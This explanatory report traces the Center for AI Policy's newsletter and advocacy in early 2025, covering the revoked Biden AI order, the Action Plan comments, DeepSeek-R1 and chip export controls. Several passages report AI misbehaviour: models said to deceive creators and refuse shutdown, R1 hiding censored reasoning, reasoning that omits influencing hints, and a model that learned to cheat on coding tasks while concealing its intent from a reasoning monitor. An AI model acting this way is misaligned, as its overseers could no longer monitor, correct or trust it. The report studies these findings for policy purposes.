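# The Center for AI Policy's newsletter AI Policy Weekly, January to March 2025

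## The Center for AI Policy and how its newsletter was made

*AI Policy Weekly* was a free newsletter about artificial intelligence and the US government. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy nonprofit in Washington, published it on Substack from December 2023 until the organization ran out of money in the spring of 2025. CAIP wanted Congress to write binding safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

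In the first three months of 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that unsettled stock markets. The United States also declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The newsletter had all of this to cover, and its author worked for an organization with a stake in it.

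### What CAIP asked of Congress

CAIP began work in 2023, and Jason Green-Lowe led it as executive director. In the *AI Policy Weekly* entry on Reletter, a newsletter directory, CAIP describes itself as a nonpartisan research organization that also does advocacy "to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI". It interpreted those risks broadly. It endorsed a bill on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, the conventional core of the subject, but its staff also wrote about AI systems that lie to their developers, and one opinion piece from February 2025 treated AI-themed Super Bowl commercials as a first step toward the "gradual disempowerment" of humanity.

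Much of CAIP's work consisted of holding briefings for congressional staff. It held its first House briefing in January 2024, on President Biden's AI order, and followed it with sessions on elections, the workforce, privacy, education and music. For a March 2025 briefing on cybersecurity, it booked a Harvard researcher, a vice president of the security company Palo Alto Networks and fellows from two policy centers. The program included a demonstration of an AI agent that automates spear phishing, which is sending fraudulent messages tailored to one victim. CAIP also ran a tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency services, wrote five questions it hoped senators would ask the nominee for commerce secretary, and filed comments with federal agencies.

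The rest was writing, mostly argument. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP work* page, a dated list of its publications, has 32 entries for the first quarter of 2025. CAIP labeled 20 of them "opinion" and one "research". That is a lot of opinion writing for such a small staff, and it doesn't include the newsletter.

On January 7, CAIP published an op-ed in *The Hill* with a headline about Congress having "dropped the ball" on AI safety. CAIP complained that two years of deliberation had produced careful analysis but no law. Nine days later, it urged Congress to renew the House's bipartisan AI task force, whose main product had been a 273-page report. The two positions are compatible but in some tension, because CAIP thought Congress had studied AI enough and still needed the members who had worked on the task force.

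Its answer to that bind was to ask for less. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump took office, CAIP released its 2025 proposals for Congress, a set of three measures:

- protection for whistleblowers at AI companies
- safety planning for frontier models, meaning the most capable systems of the day
- stronger cybersecurity

CAIP called the set its "2025 Action Plan". It is unrelated to the White House AI Action Plan, which Trump called for in an order he signed two days later. CAIP acknowledged that the three measures were a stopgap. Support for the larger changes it wanted would "take time", so in the meantime offices could move on proposals that were small, "shovel-ready" and, in its view, easy for anyone to agree with.

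CAIP endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar retaliation against people who work on AI systems and report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or unaddressed dangers. The argument for it is that employees often learn of a problem long before an outside regulator could, but without legal protection they risk their jobs by reporting it. One objection is that such a law would let departing staff take trade secrets. In June 2025, after announcing its closure, CAIP published a research report on how to design the protections to prevent this. The bill was then still waiting for a vote.

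CAIP made the larger changes at the end of April, when it published its model bill, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The bill would have required testing and independent verification of advanced AI systems, set security requirements for hardware, and created a federal body to oversee the field.

### Three stories a week

The newsletter was originally called *3-Shot Learning* because it gave readers three stories. The name was a pun on "few-shot learning", the machine learning term for showing a model a handful of examples before asking it to do a task. The later name, *AI Policy Weekly*, was plainer and better suited to the audience, which CAIP defined in the opening lines of each issue as "U.S. AI policy professionals".

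Jakub Kraus, CAIP's Technical Content Lead, was the newsletter's primary author. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Jakub Kraus* page, he held a degree in data science and mathematics from the University of Michigan, where he had led the Michigan AI Safety Initiative, a field-building group for students. He had also taught online courses on AI safety and worked as a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety, a separate organization with a similar name and its own newsletter. At CAIP he shared credit for the podcast. Six of the ten items on his staff page are briefings for Congress, and only two are opinion pieces. He published one opinion piece in the first quarter of 2025, on the AI measures of Biden's last days in office. Kraus therefore did not write most of CAIP's polemics, which may partly explain the newsletter's even tone.

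Kraus kept to the weekly schedule. Issue #15 covered the chipmaker NVIDIA's annual conference in March 2024, and issue #67 appeared during the same conference a year later, 52 issues on. At that rate, the issues from the first quarter of 2025 run from about #56 to #68. The evidence for how Kraus put an issue together comes from #67, published around March 20, 2025, and the farewell issue, #77, published around the end of May. One ordinary issue is limited evidence for a whole quarter, but the format was fixed and #67 has all of its parts. It opens with three stories, followed by a notice of any CAIP event, "CAIP News" and a quote of the week. It ends with the author's name and a request for feedback, story ideas and music recommendations.

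### Issue #67, story by story

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #67* covered three subjects: public comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, a tool from the games company Roblox that generates 3D objects, and student cheating. The last two are not obviously related to the center's mission.

The lead was about government action, as leads generally seem to have been. Issues #74 to #76, from the newsletter's last weeks, opened with a Trump administration budget request, a Copyright Office report on AI training and an administration move on AI infrastructure. In #67 Kraus listed one recommendation from each of 24 organizations, nearly all without comment. He put CAIP's own first but otherwise gave it no special treatment. One of the few he explained was a proposal that the federal government prepare to back companies that challenge state AI laws in court. CAIP had good reason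 to dislike the idea, since it had campaigned for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and condemned the governor's veto of it in September 2024, but Kraus described what the proposal would do in one neutral sentence.

The Roblox story contains only product news. The company had unveiled Cube 3D, a system that turns a typed request such as "generate orange safety cone" into a digital object within seconds. Kraus explained that some rival systems build 3D models from flat images, whereas Cube 3D breaks shapes into small units of data, called tokens, and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. He added that more than 85 million people used Roblox each day in late 2024, for an average of 2.4 hours. The story ends with a line about virtual worlds becoming "as easy to create as they are to imagine".

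Kraus made no policy recommendation in the item about Roblox's model, though there was an opportunity to. Roblox planned to release a version of the model for anyone to use, and CAIP had published a research report on the governance of open-source AI only five weeks earlier.

The same week, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published research showing that the length of the tasks these systems could complete was growing fast. For an organization worried about catastrophe, this was surely bigger news than orange safety cones, but Kraus put it further down, under "CAIP News", as a link to a blog post by his colleague Joe Kwon. He seems to have picked the top three items for breadth, trusting that policy staff who saw enough concrete examples would take the technology seriously. He came close to saying this in the farewell issue, where he wrote that policymakers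 who want to prepare the country "must start by understanding AI's current capabilities".

The newsletter's advocacy begins to show in its story about cheating. Kraus took most of the facts from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Matt Barnum and Deepa Seetharaman, whom he credited by name. He retold the case of a 17-year-old in New Jersey who had used chatbots for dozens of assignments and got caught once. He also described the reporters' test of a detection tool, which identified a ChatGPT text as machine-written but rated it fully human after they ran it through "humanizing" software. That test involved only one text. Firmer evidence came from an experiment at a British university, where researchers secretly submitted AI-written exam answers. The answers went undetected 94% of the time and earned higher grades on average than real students' work.

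Midway through the story, Kraus gave his own judgment that "AI companies largely deflect responsibility." His only support was a quotation from a member of OpenAI's education team, who had said that the company "did not invent cheating". One remark from one company is weak evidence for a claim about an industry. The claim is also the one readers would most expect from CAIP, whose whole program assumed that the companies would not police themselves. Kraus asked nothing of Congress, but he ended the story by sending readers to CAIP's website for its September 2024 report on AI in education.

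After the news stories, Kraus stopped writing like a reporter, as the headings made clear. Kraus invited readers to the cybersecurity briefing and told them that CAIP had written to the White House budget office, urging it to keep and improve the requirements for testing AI models before agencies buy them. CAIP's Claudia Wilson had also led a comment on draft federal guidance about the misuse of AI models. Kraus noted that the online journal *Just Security* had mentioned CAIP's recommendations. The quote of the week came from Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive of the investment firm Bridgewater, who advised people to "prep yourself for a wide range of outcomes".

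None of the three stories in #67 follows its facts with a demand. An aide who read only the top half would have been informed and, apart from one sentence about the companies, hardly lobbied. This arrangement presumably brought CAIP regular readers for the bottom half.

### The end of the money

About ten weeks later, *AI Policy Weekly #77* departed from the newsletter's usual format. In it, Kraus told readers that CAIP was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding" after two years of advocacy. He wrote that new donations might still revive CAIP and some small projects might continue, but that it was essentially closed for the foreseeable future.

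The staff spent their last normal week finishing projects. Wilson completed an estimate of what the model bill would cost the public and private sectors. Kwon, who had recently published a long report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), published an article calling on AI companies to adopt shared, transparent ways of evaluating their models. Green-Lowe wrote "An Activist View of AI Governance", an essay that, by Kraus's account, explained in great detail why AI advocates deserve funding. CAIP had made a related complaint in September 2024, when it said OpenAI's growing lobbying operation was crowding out talk of safety. If that is right, the companies face even less opposition in Congress when a safety group loses its donors.

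Kraus wrote three reflections instead of the week's three stories, and he argued openly in them. The first is a list of 32 things AI could already do. It is a strange mixture, ranging from predicting the structures of large biological molecules and solving olympiad mathematics problems at silver-medal level to preserving Darth Vader's voice and tasting whether a drink is still fresh. Kraus did not separate measured results from company demonstrations or note how reliably a system did each task, so the list is more useful for countering complacency than for assessing what AI could do.

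The second reflection is about hardware, and its numbers are more reliable. In 2012 researchers trained one of the world's best models on two chips, while the top models of 2025 took tens of thousands. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue from data centers rose nearly twelvefold in just over three years, from $3.3 billion to $39.1 billion. Kraus reasoned that more computing power makes models stronger, partly because engineers can process more data and partly because they can run more experiments and find better training methods. With trillions of dollars on the way, Kraus expected capabilities to keep climbing.

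Kraus then turned to Congress, which since December 2023 had passed defense programs, easier permits for nuclear plants and chip factories, a law that might ban TikTok, and another against the spread of nonconsensual intimate images. By his description, none of these required the developers of advanced AI to test their systems or submit to oversight. He contrasted them with eight bills that CAIP had endorsed but Congress had not passed, including the whistleblower bill, and told Congress to pass them "without delay". The stories in #67 report facts but never make a recommendation like this one, which Kraus made when CAIP had almost no resources left for lobbying.

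For the last quote of the week, Kraus chose a line from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." He had used it once before, in issue #4, and read it as support for CAIP's belief that the leading AI companies needed better incentives to keep their systems from doing catastrophic harm. One commenter, who was raising money for another AI governance project, called the news unfortunate and wanted to hear more about what had gone wrong with the funding.

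CAIP continued to publish for a short time. Kraus released a seventeenth episode of his *Center for AI Policy Podcast* on June 7, an interview with the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and the whistleblower report followed on June 19. About a month after the farewell, the newsletter's subscribers received one more message, which described CAIP's operations as "paused" and recommended another newsletter, *The Output*. Kraus had hoped to continue publishing similar analysis under his own name. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later took him on as a Tarbell fellow, and he appeared on its podcast to discuss President Trump's order on federal preemption of state AI laws.

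## From the revoked Biden order to the call for comments on an AI Action Plan

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it was the main federal policy on AI safety until January 2025. It mostly assigned work to federal agencies. According to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), the Commerce Department had to set up reporting requirements for developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had to write guidance on how agencies buy and use AI.

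The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company training such a model had to tell the government what it was doing, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel these reports. But he did not give the government power to block the release of a model that did badly in those tests, and AFP's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025) called the policy "largely voluntary".

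In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports quarterly. CAIP supported the idea in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorize the requirement explicitly. Congress never did, so the requirement could last only as long as the order.

### What the revocation ended

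Trump revoked the order within hours of being sworn in, through Executive Order 14148, which also canceled dozens of Biden's other orders. The reporting requirement lost its legal basis before BIS had finished its rule. In *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), a contributor to the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change. He thought Biden's "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" would stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to their advantage.

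Work that agencies had already done under the order outlasted it. OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI stayed in force, and the AI Safety Institute kept operating. Biden's separate orders also survived, including one from January 14 that opened federal sites to private data centers. Trump liked that idea, which Alabama Public Radio (2025) called "a rare bit of common ground" between the two administrations. He revoked the January 14 order only on July 23, when he signed one of his own, according to US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

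Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave senior officials 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Trump did not name any existing policy that was holding AI back. OMB had 60 days to revise its memoranda, which required agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public. For a few months, it was unclear how much of Biden's policy would remain, and groups like CAIP could still argue for keeping parts of it.

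### Six questions for a new president

The day after Trump signed the new order, Kraus published a timeline of the transition, *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025), on CAIP's website. Its eight entries cover eleven days. Four are Biden's: two sets of chip export controls, the data center order, and a cybersecurity order with a section on AI. The other four are the revocation, Trump's steps to expand energy production, the Stargate data center project, and Executive Order 14179.

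One of the energy measures declared a "national energy emergency", which the law firm Pillsbury linked to the power demands of AI data centers. Another law firm, Mintz (2025), reported that Trump promised to use an emergency declaration to speed up permits for Stargate.

Kraus observed that Trump had not yet touched any of the AI measures from Biden's last week. He thought this understandable, since both presidents cared about cybersecurity, energy and competition with China, and the chip rules were too complicated to rewrite in a few days. He then put six questions to the new administration:

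- How much money should BIS get to enforce export controls and stop chip smuggling to China?
- What security standards would protect data centers, software and trade secrets from spies and hackers?
- What test results or other criteria should decide whether a company may export the weights of a closed model?
- What should cloud providers do when foreign customers want to train large models?
- What should the standards agency NIST do next to make AI more reliable?
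- Are large AI developers building critical infrastructure, and if so, who will make sure they report cyber incidents promptly?

Most of these questions are about keeping American technology from others, a subject on which a Republican White House might listen. Kraus did not ask what would replace the reports that the government had required from developers until that Monday, or whether anyone outside the companies should check a model before its release. Seven weeks later, CAIP called outside checks its number one priority.

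### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate on January 21, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The companies planned to spend an initial $100 billion, and $500 billion over four years, on data centers for OpenAI. Kraus wrote, with appropriate caution, that the new company "hopes to invest" the money. Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin* reported that the project mostly built on plans already widely known. Fortune (2025) quoted the promise of "hundreds of thousands of American jobs" and said readers would be right to have questions. By April 2026, an entry on *The Stargate Project* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies listed nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and over 25,000 on-site jobs. The two job figures are not directly comparable, because on-site jobs are only part of the employment a project creates.

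CAIP responded with an essay, *What's at the Other End of Stargate*. CAIP supported American dominance in AI but doubted that new data centers would secure it. It argued that American companies lose much of what they invent, either because they publish it openly or because their security is too weak to keep out hackers and spies. If China can obtain new American technology within months, more data centers will speed up both countries without widening the gap between them. CAIP therefore wanted AI companies to share good security practices with outside researchers and to report major cyber incidents to the government.

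The essay also raised concerns about superintelligence, meaning software that far outperforms people at every task. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to build it, and CAIP asked how anyone would earn a living if he succeeded and why people should expect such systems to treat them kindly. The argument about China doesn't address these concerns, because better security would keep a superintelligent system from being stolen but would not make it safe for the country that built it. CAIP proposed investing in aligning AI with human values and passing a bill on weapons of mass destruction that Senator Mitt Romney had introduced in the previous Congress. The essay gave both proposals much less space than security, and neither would have limited what Stargate's data centers could train.

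CAIP praised part of Executive Order 14179, the statement that the purpose of dominance is "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It treated this statement as a promise it could hold the administration to.

### The request for comments

On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information about the action plan. OSTP asked people which policies most belonged in the plan and suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, open-source development, cybersecurity, explainability, procurement and export controls. Comments were due on March 15.

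In issue #67, Kraus reported over 8,000 responses, most of them still private. The final count was over 10,000, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a guide for commenters, said they were entitled to a "reasoned response". That was optimistic, because although agencies have to address significant comments when they write binding rules, a request for information only collects advice, and the White House could ignore any of it.

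CAIP sent its comment on March 11. In the executive summary of its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), it claimed that advanced models "deceive their creators, and refuse human orders to shut down" and warned that a total loss of control could kill millions of people. Researchers had seen such behavior mostly in staged tests, and CAIP did not say in the summary how often it occurred. CAIP mainly recommended third-party national security audits of advanced AI, which it expected to help security agencies understand the threats and to verify that leading American models were secure.

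Five more proposals followed:

- **Cyber incidents.** CAIP wanted the government to recognize frontier AI as essential infrastructure and so gather data on attacks. Operators of critical infrastructure were already the subject of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which CAIP wanted Congress to extend to AI companies.
- **Explainability.** The National Science Foundation should speed up its research into how models reach their outputs.
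- **Export controls.** BIS should hire more field agents. CAIP later put the agency's needs at $75 million more a year, plus $100 million at once for its computer systems.
- **Emergency planning.** The government should insist that frontier developers take part. In 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA had run a tabletop exercise on AI incidents with companies, which CAIP wanted to make compulsory for them.
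- **Drones.** The government should protect civilians from drone attacks.

The summary does not specify whether the audits would be compulsory, but a day later CAIP issued a press release titled *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025). It explained the idea more fully on March 26 in *The Elite Eight* (2025), a list of proposals. Independent experts would evaluate every new model above some level of capability, and a company could deploy the model only once it had been "demonstrated to be secure". This went much further than Biden's order, which only required companies to submit reports.

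None of this appeared in the newsletter's lead story. Kraus used the proposal on cyber incidents to represent CAIP and left out the audits, which readers could find through a link near the end of the issue to the full response. He may have chosen the proposal that policy staff would find easiest to accept.

CAIP also wrote to OMB on March 17 about the memoranda under revision. *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025) lists five things CAIP wanted agencies to test before buying a model: how often it makes things up, whether it follows human commands, how well it resists attacks, whether it could help cause destruction, and whether it keeps classified data private. The AI Safety Institute would coordinate the testing. On March 6, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, had joined over a dozen organizations in asking OMB to keep agencies' public inventories of their AI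 uses and the minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety.

OMB issued its new memoranda on April 3. They kept much of the Biden-era policy on safe and responsible AI, which the law firm McCarter & English (2025) described as a target for removal. Agencies still had to publish inventories and to test AI before using it for "high-impact" purposes. OMB did not adopt CAIP's five-part test or put the AI Safety Institute in charge.

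### Who should check the models

Many of the groups that commented agreed that advanced AI should be tested for national security risks, but they disagreed about who should test it and whether companies could refuse.

OpenAI wanted cooperation with the government to be voluntary and, in return, federal law to override state AI laws. Kraus quoted a different part of its comment, a call for global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei chips. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that promotes innovation, asked for a "fast and effective national security-focused model evaluation capacity", which would have put the expertise inside the government and examined both Chinese and American models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) presented security and reliability testing as a way to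 build trust in American AI, a more commercial argument than CAIP's.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, came closer to a mandate. It proposed requiring developers of state-of-the-art models who receive government contracts to show strong safeguards against the models' use in making bioweapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A company could avoid the requirement by giving up the contracts. The Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, so CAIP was not the most radical group to comment. The Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* argued instead that heavy regulation had held back telecommunications, airlines and energy until deregulation in the 1970s and 1980s, and that it would hold back AI in the same way.

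The best argument for mandatory audits is that a developer has good reason to think well of its own product and loses money when it delays a release. If the model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never bought it. CAIP complained that the country was relying on companies' "own marketing materials" to conclude that their products were under control. That is unfair to the companies that published real safety tests, but they chose which tests to run and could stop publishing at any time. Under a voluntary system, the developer that most needs checking can also decline to be audited.

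CAIP's version had practical problems, though. In 2025 nobody could demonstrate that a large model was secure in any strong sense. Testers could show that they had failed to make a model do something dangerous, but this is weaker evidence because a more skilled attacker might succeed. The capability threshold was also hard to apply, since an auditor has to test a model to find out whether it needs an audit. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations avoided that difficulty, but it measured only the computation used in training and would miss a dangerous model trained with less. Finally, an audit before deployment comes too late to prevent theft during training, the danger CAIP had stressed in its essay on Stargate.

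The warning about regulatory capture applies here too, but less strongly. Google can afford a multimillion-dollar audit more easily than a startup can, though a threshold set high enough would exempt nearly all startups. A bigger risk is that developers would choose and pay their auditors, who would then want to keep their clients.

CAIP said its idea had "support from both industry and Congress", but its evidence was weaker than that. Anthropic had asked for strong federal testing capabilities, and Google wanted the government to work with industry on standards and protocols. *FMF Response* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, backed continued national security testing. In the statements CAIP cited, none of the three organizations asked for a law that would keep a model off the market until an outsider approved it. CAIP also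 mentioned a bipartisan bill envisioning a federal review of advanced models' safeguards, which was much closer to its idea but had not passed.

The White House could not create a binding duty to undergo audits through an action plan alone. It would have needed authority from Congress or a bold reading of an existing law, and Trump had just revoked a milder requirement that rested on such a reading. CAIP's proposal probably had very little chance in 2025, and CAIP must have mainly hoped to put the idea in front of people who might want it later.

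### CAIP's list and the plan of July 23

The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, one day after the deadline. The 28-page plan sets out dozens of policies. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* noted that the plan's measures on data center permits and electricity continued Biden's work. The plan also recommends steering federal AI money away from states with restrictive AI laws, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. The full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* reproduces unofficially, touches on five of CAIP's six subjects.

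| What CAIP asked for in March | What the plan recommends |
|---|---|
| Mandatory third-party national security audits | Government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. No mandate and no independent auditors |
| Frontier AI as essential infrastructure, to gather data on cyber incidents | A center for sharing information about AI security threats. No new reporting duty for AI developers |
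| Faster explainability research at the National Science Foundation | A research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defense research agency DARPA with the foundation's help |
| More field agents to enforce chip export controls | Work with intelligence agencies on enforcement, more monitoring abroad, and a look at chips that can verify their location |
| Required participation of frontier developers in emergency planning | AI in the standards and playbooks for responding to cyber incidents, with help from industry. No requirement to take part |
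| Protection of civilians from drone attacks | No matching measure |

CAIP did best on explainability research, where it had asked the government to fund science. It also got much of what it wanted on export controls. Wherever it had asked the government to impose requirements on companies, the plan offers cooperation instead. Many other comments covered the same subjects, so the overlap is not evidence that the White House took ideas from CAIP. CAIP had been closed for about two months when the plan came out and could not follow up.

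OSTP announced in an April notice in the Federal Register (2025) that it would also draw on the comments for a national AI research plan. Following the action plan, it issued another request for information, this time asking which federal regulations were hindering AI. It explained the request in a September notice in the Federal Register (2025).

### Voluntary model reviews in 2026

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump returned to testing frontier models on June 2, 2026, with an executive order that set up a voluntary system of evaluation and early government access. Developers can decline to take part, whereas CAIP had wanted independent experts to decide whether a model was secure enough to deploy. The Week's *AI*, a roundup of opinion on the White House's change of direction, cited the technology writer Casey Newton, who thought the administration should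 have taken fears about AI seriously all along.

The new system was itself hard to check. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish the confidential framework behind the order. Work from a fellowship program at the Federation of American Scientists also noted that the order had no established criteria for who could be a "trusted partner". The proposed remedy included having federally funded research centers assess the evaluation standards as third parties. With no stake in selling the models, the centers would have been more independent than auditors paid by a developer.

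## DeepSeek-R1, chip export controls and open models

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 did about as well on tests as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download the model's weights and use them under the permissive MIT license, but it did not release the training data, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

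### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in late December. It mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. DeepSeek described two versions in its paper on R1.

For the first, R1-Zero, the company skipped the usual step of showing the model worked examples. It had V3 work on math, coding and other problems whose answers a program could check, writing several solutions to each. It rewarded solutions that were correct and in the right format. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer solutions and began rechecking its steps. Its score on AIME, a competition for strong high school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

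R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages midway. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. It then retrained V3 on about 800,000 samples, most of them solutions from the intermediate model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, about 27 times as much.

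### The $6 million figure and the market fall

The most quoted number about DeepSeek, a training cost of about $6 million, was for V3. DeepSeek priced roughly 2.79 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, as if it had rented the chips, which gives $5.58 million. This left out salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and the work of turning V3 into R1. An estimate quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. That estimate is compatible with the $5.58 million figure, which covers a single training run rather than everything DeepSeek needed to attempt one.

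On January 27, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing close to $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could match OpenAI with so few chips, the world might need fewer of them.

Trump saw cheaper AI as good news but also called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry "to be laser-focused on competing to win", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). His AI adviser, David Sacks, said DeepSeek showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order.

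### R1 in three newsletters

*Transformer*, a weekly newsletter about AI, led its January 24 issue with Stargate and covered R1 in a short item among the industry news, describing it as a model that "performs very well at very low costs". The newsletter was not published the following week, when the market fell. In the next issue, its author complained that "much too much nonsense" had appeared about DeepSeek and offered a selection of other people's analysis.

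The Center for AI Safety led issue #47 of its *AI Safety Newsletter* with R1 and analyzed the panic. It acknowledged that going from V3 to R1 had not taken much computing power, but noted that OpenAI had already shown the method would work. It argued that more computing power should still produce better reasoning models and that companies would want to run many copies of them at once. The center concluded that export controls on chips still mattered and that any safety strategy would have to account for very capable Chinese models.

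*Transformer* drew no single conclusion, but the analysts it chose mostly agreed with that. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, for instance, wanted the United States to stay ahead of China while preparing for a world in which both countries had dangerous systems. They suggested limited talks with Chinese experts on keeping AI under human control. DeepSeek did not look like a promising partner on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in his company's tests of whether models would give out hard-to-find information about bioweapons. But the previous month, DeepSeek had joined sixteen other Chinese companies in signing a set of safety commitments.

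Kraus's retrospective in the farewell issue of *AI Policy Weekly* doesn't mention DeepSeek. It doesn't show how he had covered R1 in January, but it makes clear that he thought AI investment was the story that had lasted. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $300 billion between them in 2025, with a focus on AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, announced $165 billion for new American facilities. The state-owned Bank of China promised the Chinese AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) over five years, and European governments made pledges of their own. These plans suggest that the biggest chip buyers, who had seen the same model as the investors who sold Nvidia's shares, did not think R1 had made chips less valuable. The plans are evidence only of what those buyers expected.

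### CAIP's case for transparency

CAIP was slow to take up DeepSeek. The day after the market fall, it published five questions for Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to lead the Commerce Department, which enforces chip controls. The questions in the Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2025) covered standards, the AI Safety Institute and CAIP's own legislative proposals, but none concerned chips or DeepSeek.

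Its main response came on February 5, in the Center for AI Policy's *A ‘Wake-up Call’ for AI* (2025). CAIP borrowed Trump's phrase for a different message, that people must be able to understand advanced AI before companies deploy it. The argument runs as follows:

1. When researchers asked R1 about politically sensitive subjects in the normal way, it appeared not to know about them.
2. When they prompted it differently, it revealed written reasoning that listed topics to avoid, including misconduct by the Chinese government.
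3. R1 therefore had reasoning that its answers concealed.
4. This demonstrates that "all reasoning AI systems" can form complex internal narratives quite different from what they tell users.
5. An AI system whose behavior nobody can explain cannot be safe, so developers must be transparent and submit to rigorous audits.

The fourth step goes much further than the evidence supports. R1 is only one model, and DeepSeek had an obvious reason to train it to avoid these topics, because China requires chatbots to respect political censorship. DeepSeek's success in doing so is little evidence about whether a model will hide things that nobody trained it to hide. The example does show that a developer can build concealment into a product and that users won't find it by asking ordinary questions, which is a decent argument for outside audits.

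Later research gave CAIP better evidence but also showed a problem with its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. R1 mentioned it 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%, so an American model left out this influence more often than R1 did.

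CAIP had treated the written reasoning as revealing the truth. In Chen's experiment, an auditor who relied on that reasoning would have missed the hint most of the time because the reasoning was incomplete. Written reasoning can still be useful, though. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions. A transparency rule that rewarded companies for reasoning that shows no sign of misbehavior could therefore make audits harder.

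Transformer raised a related concern that DeepSeek had rewarded R1 purely for correct answers and ignored whether people could follow its reasoning. This is true of R1-Zero, but for R1, DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to keep the reasoning in a single language. That makes the reasoning slightly easier to follow but doesn't guarantee that it is honest.

The White House took up the part of CAIP's example that concerned China. In its July 2025 action plan, as reproduced in AGORA, it directed the renamed AI Safety Institute to study advanced Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations as appropriate. The plan places no similar transparency duty on American developers.

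### Whether the chip controls had failed

The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and Biden tightened the rules twice in his last week in office. The larger measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 13, extended the controls to most of the world. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off, and the remaining countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The law firm Mintz (2025) said the rule was aimed particularly at China. The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the first time, but only for powerful closed models. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a second rule to close gaps like the one that had let chips made by TSMC reach the Chinese company Huawei.

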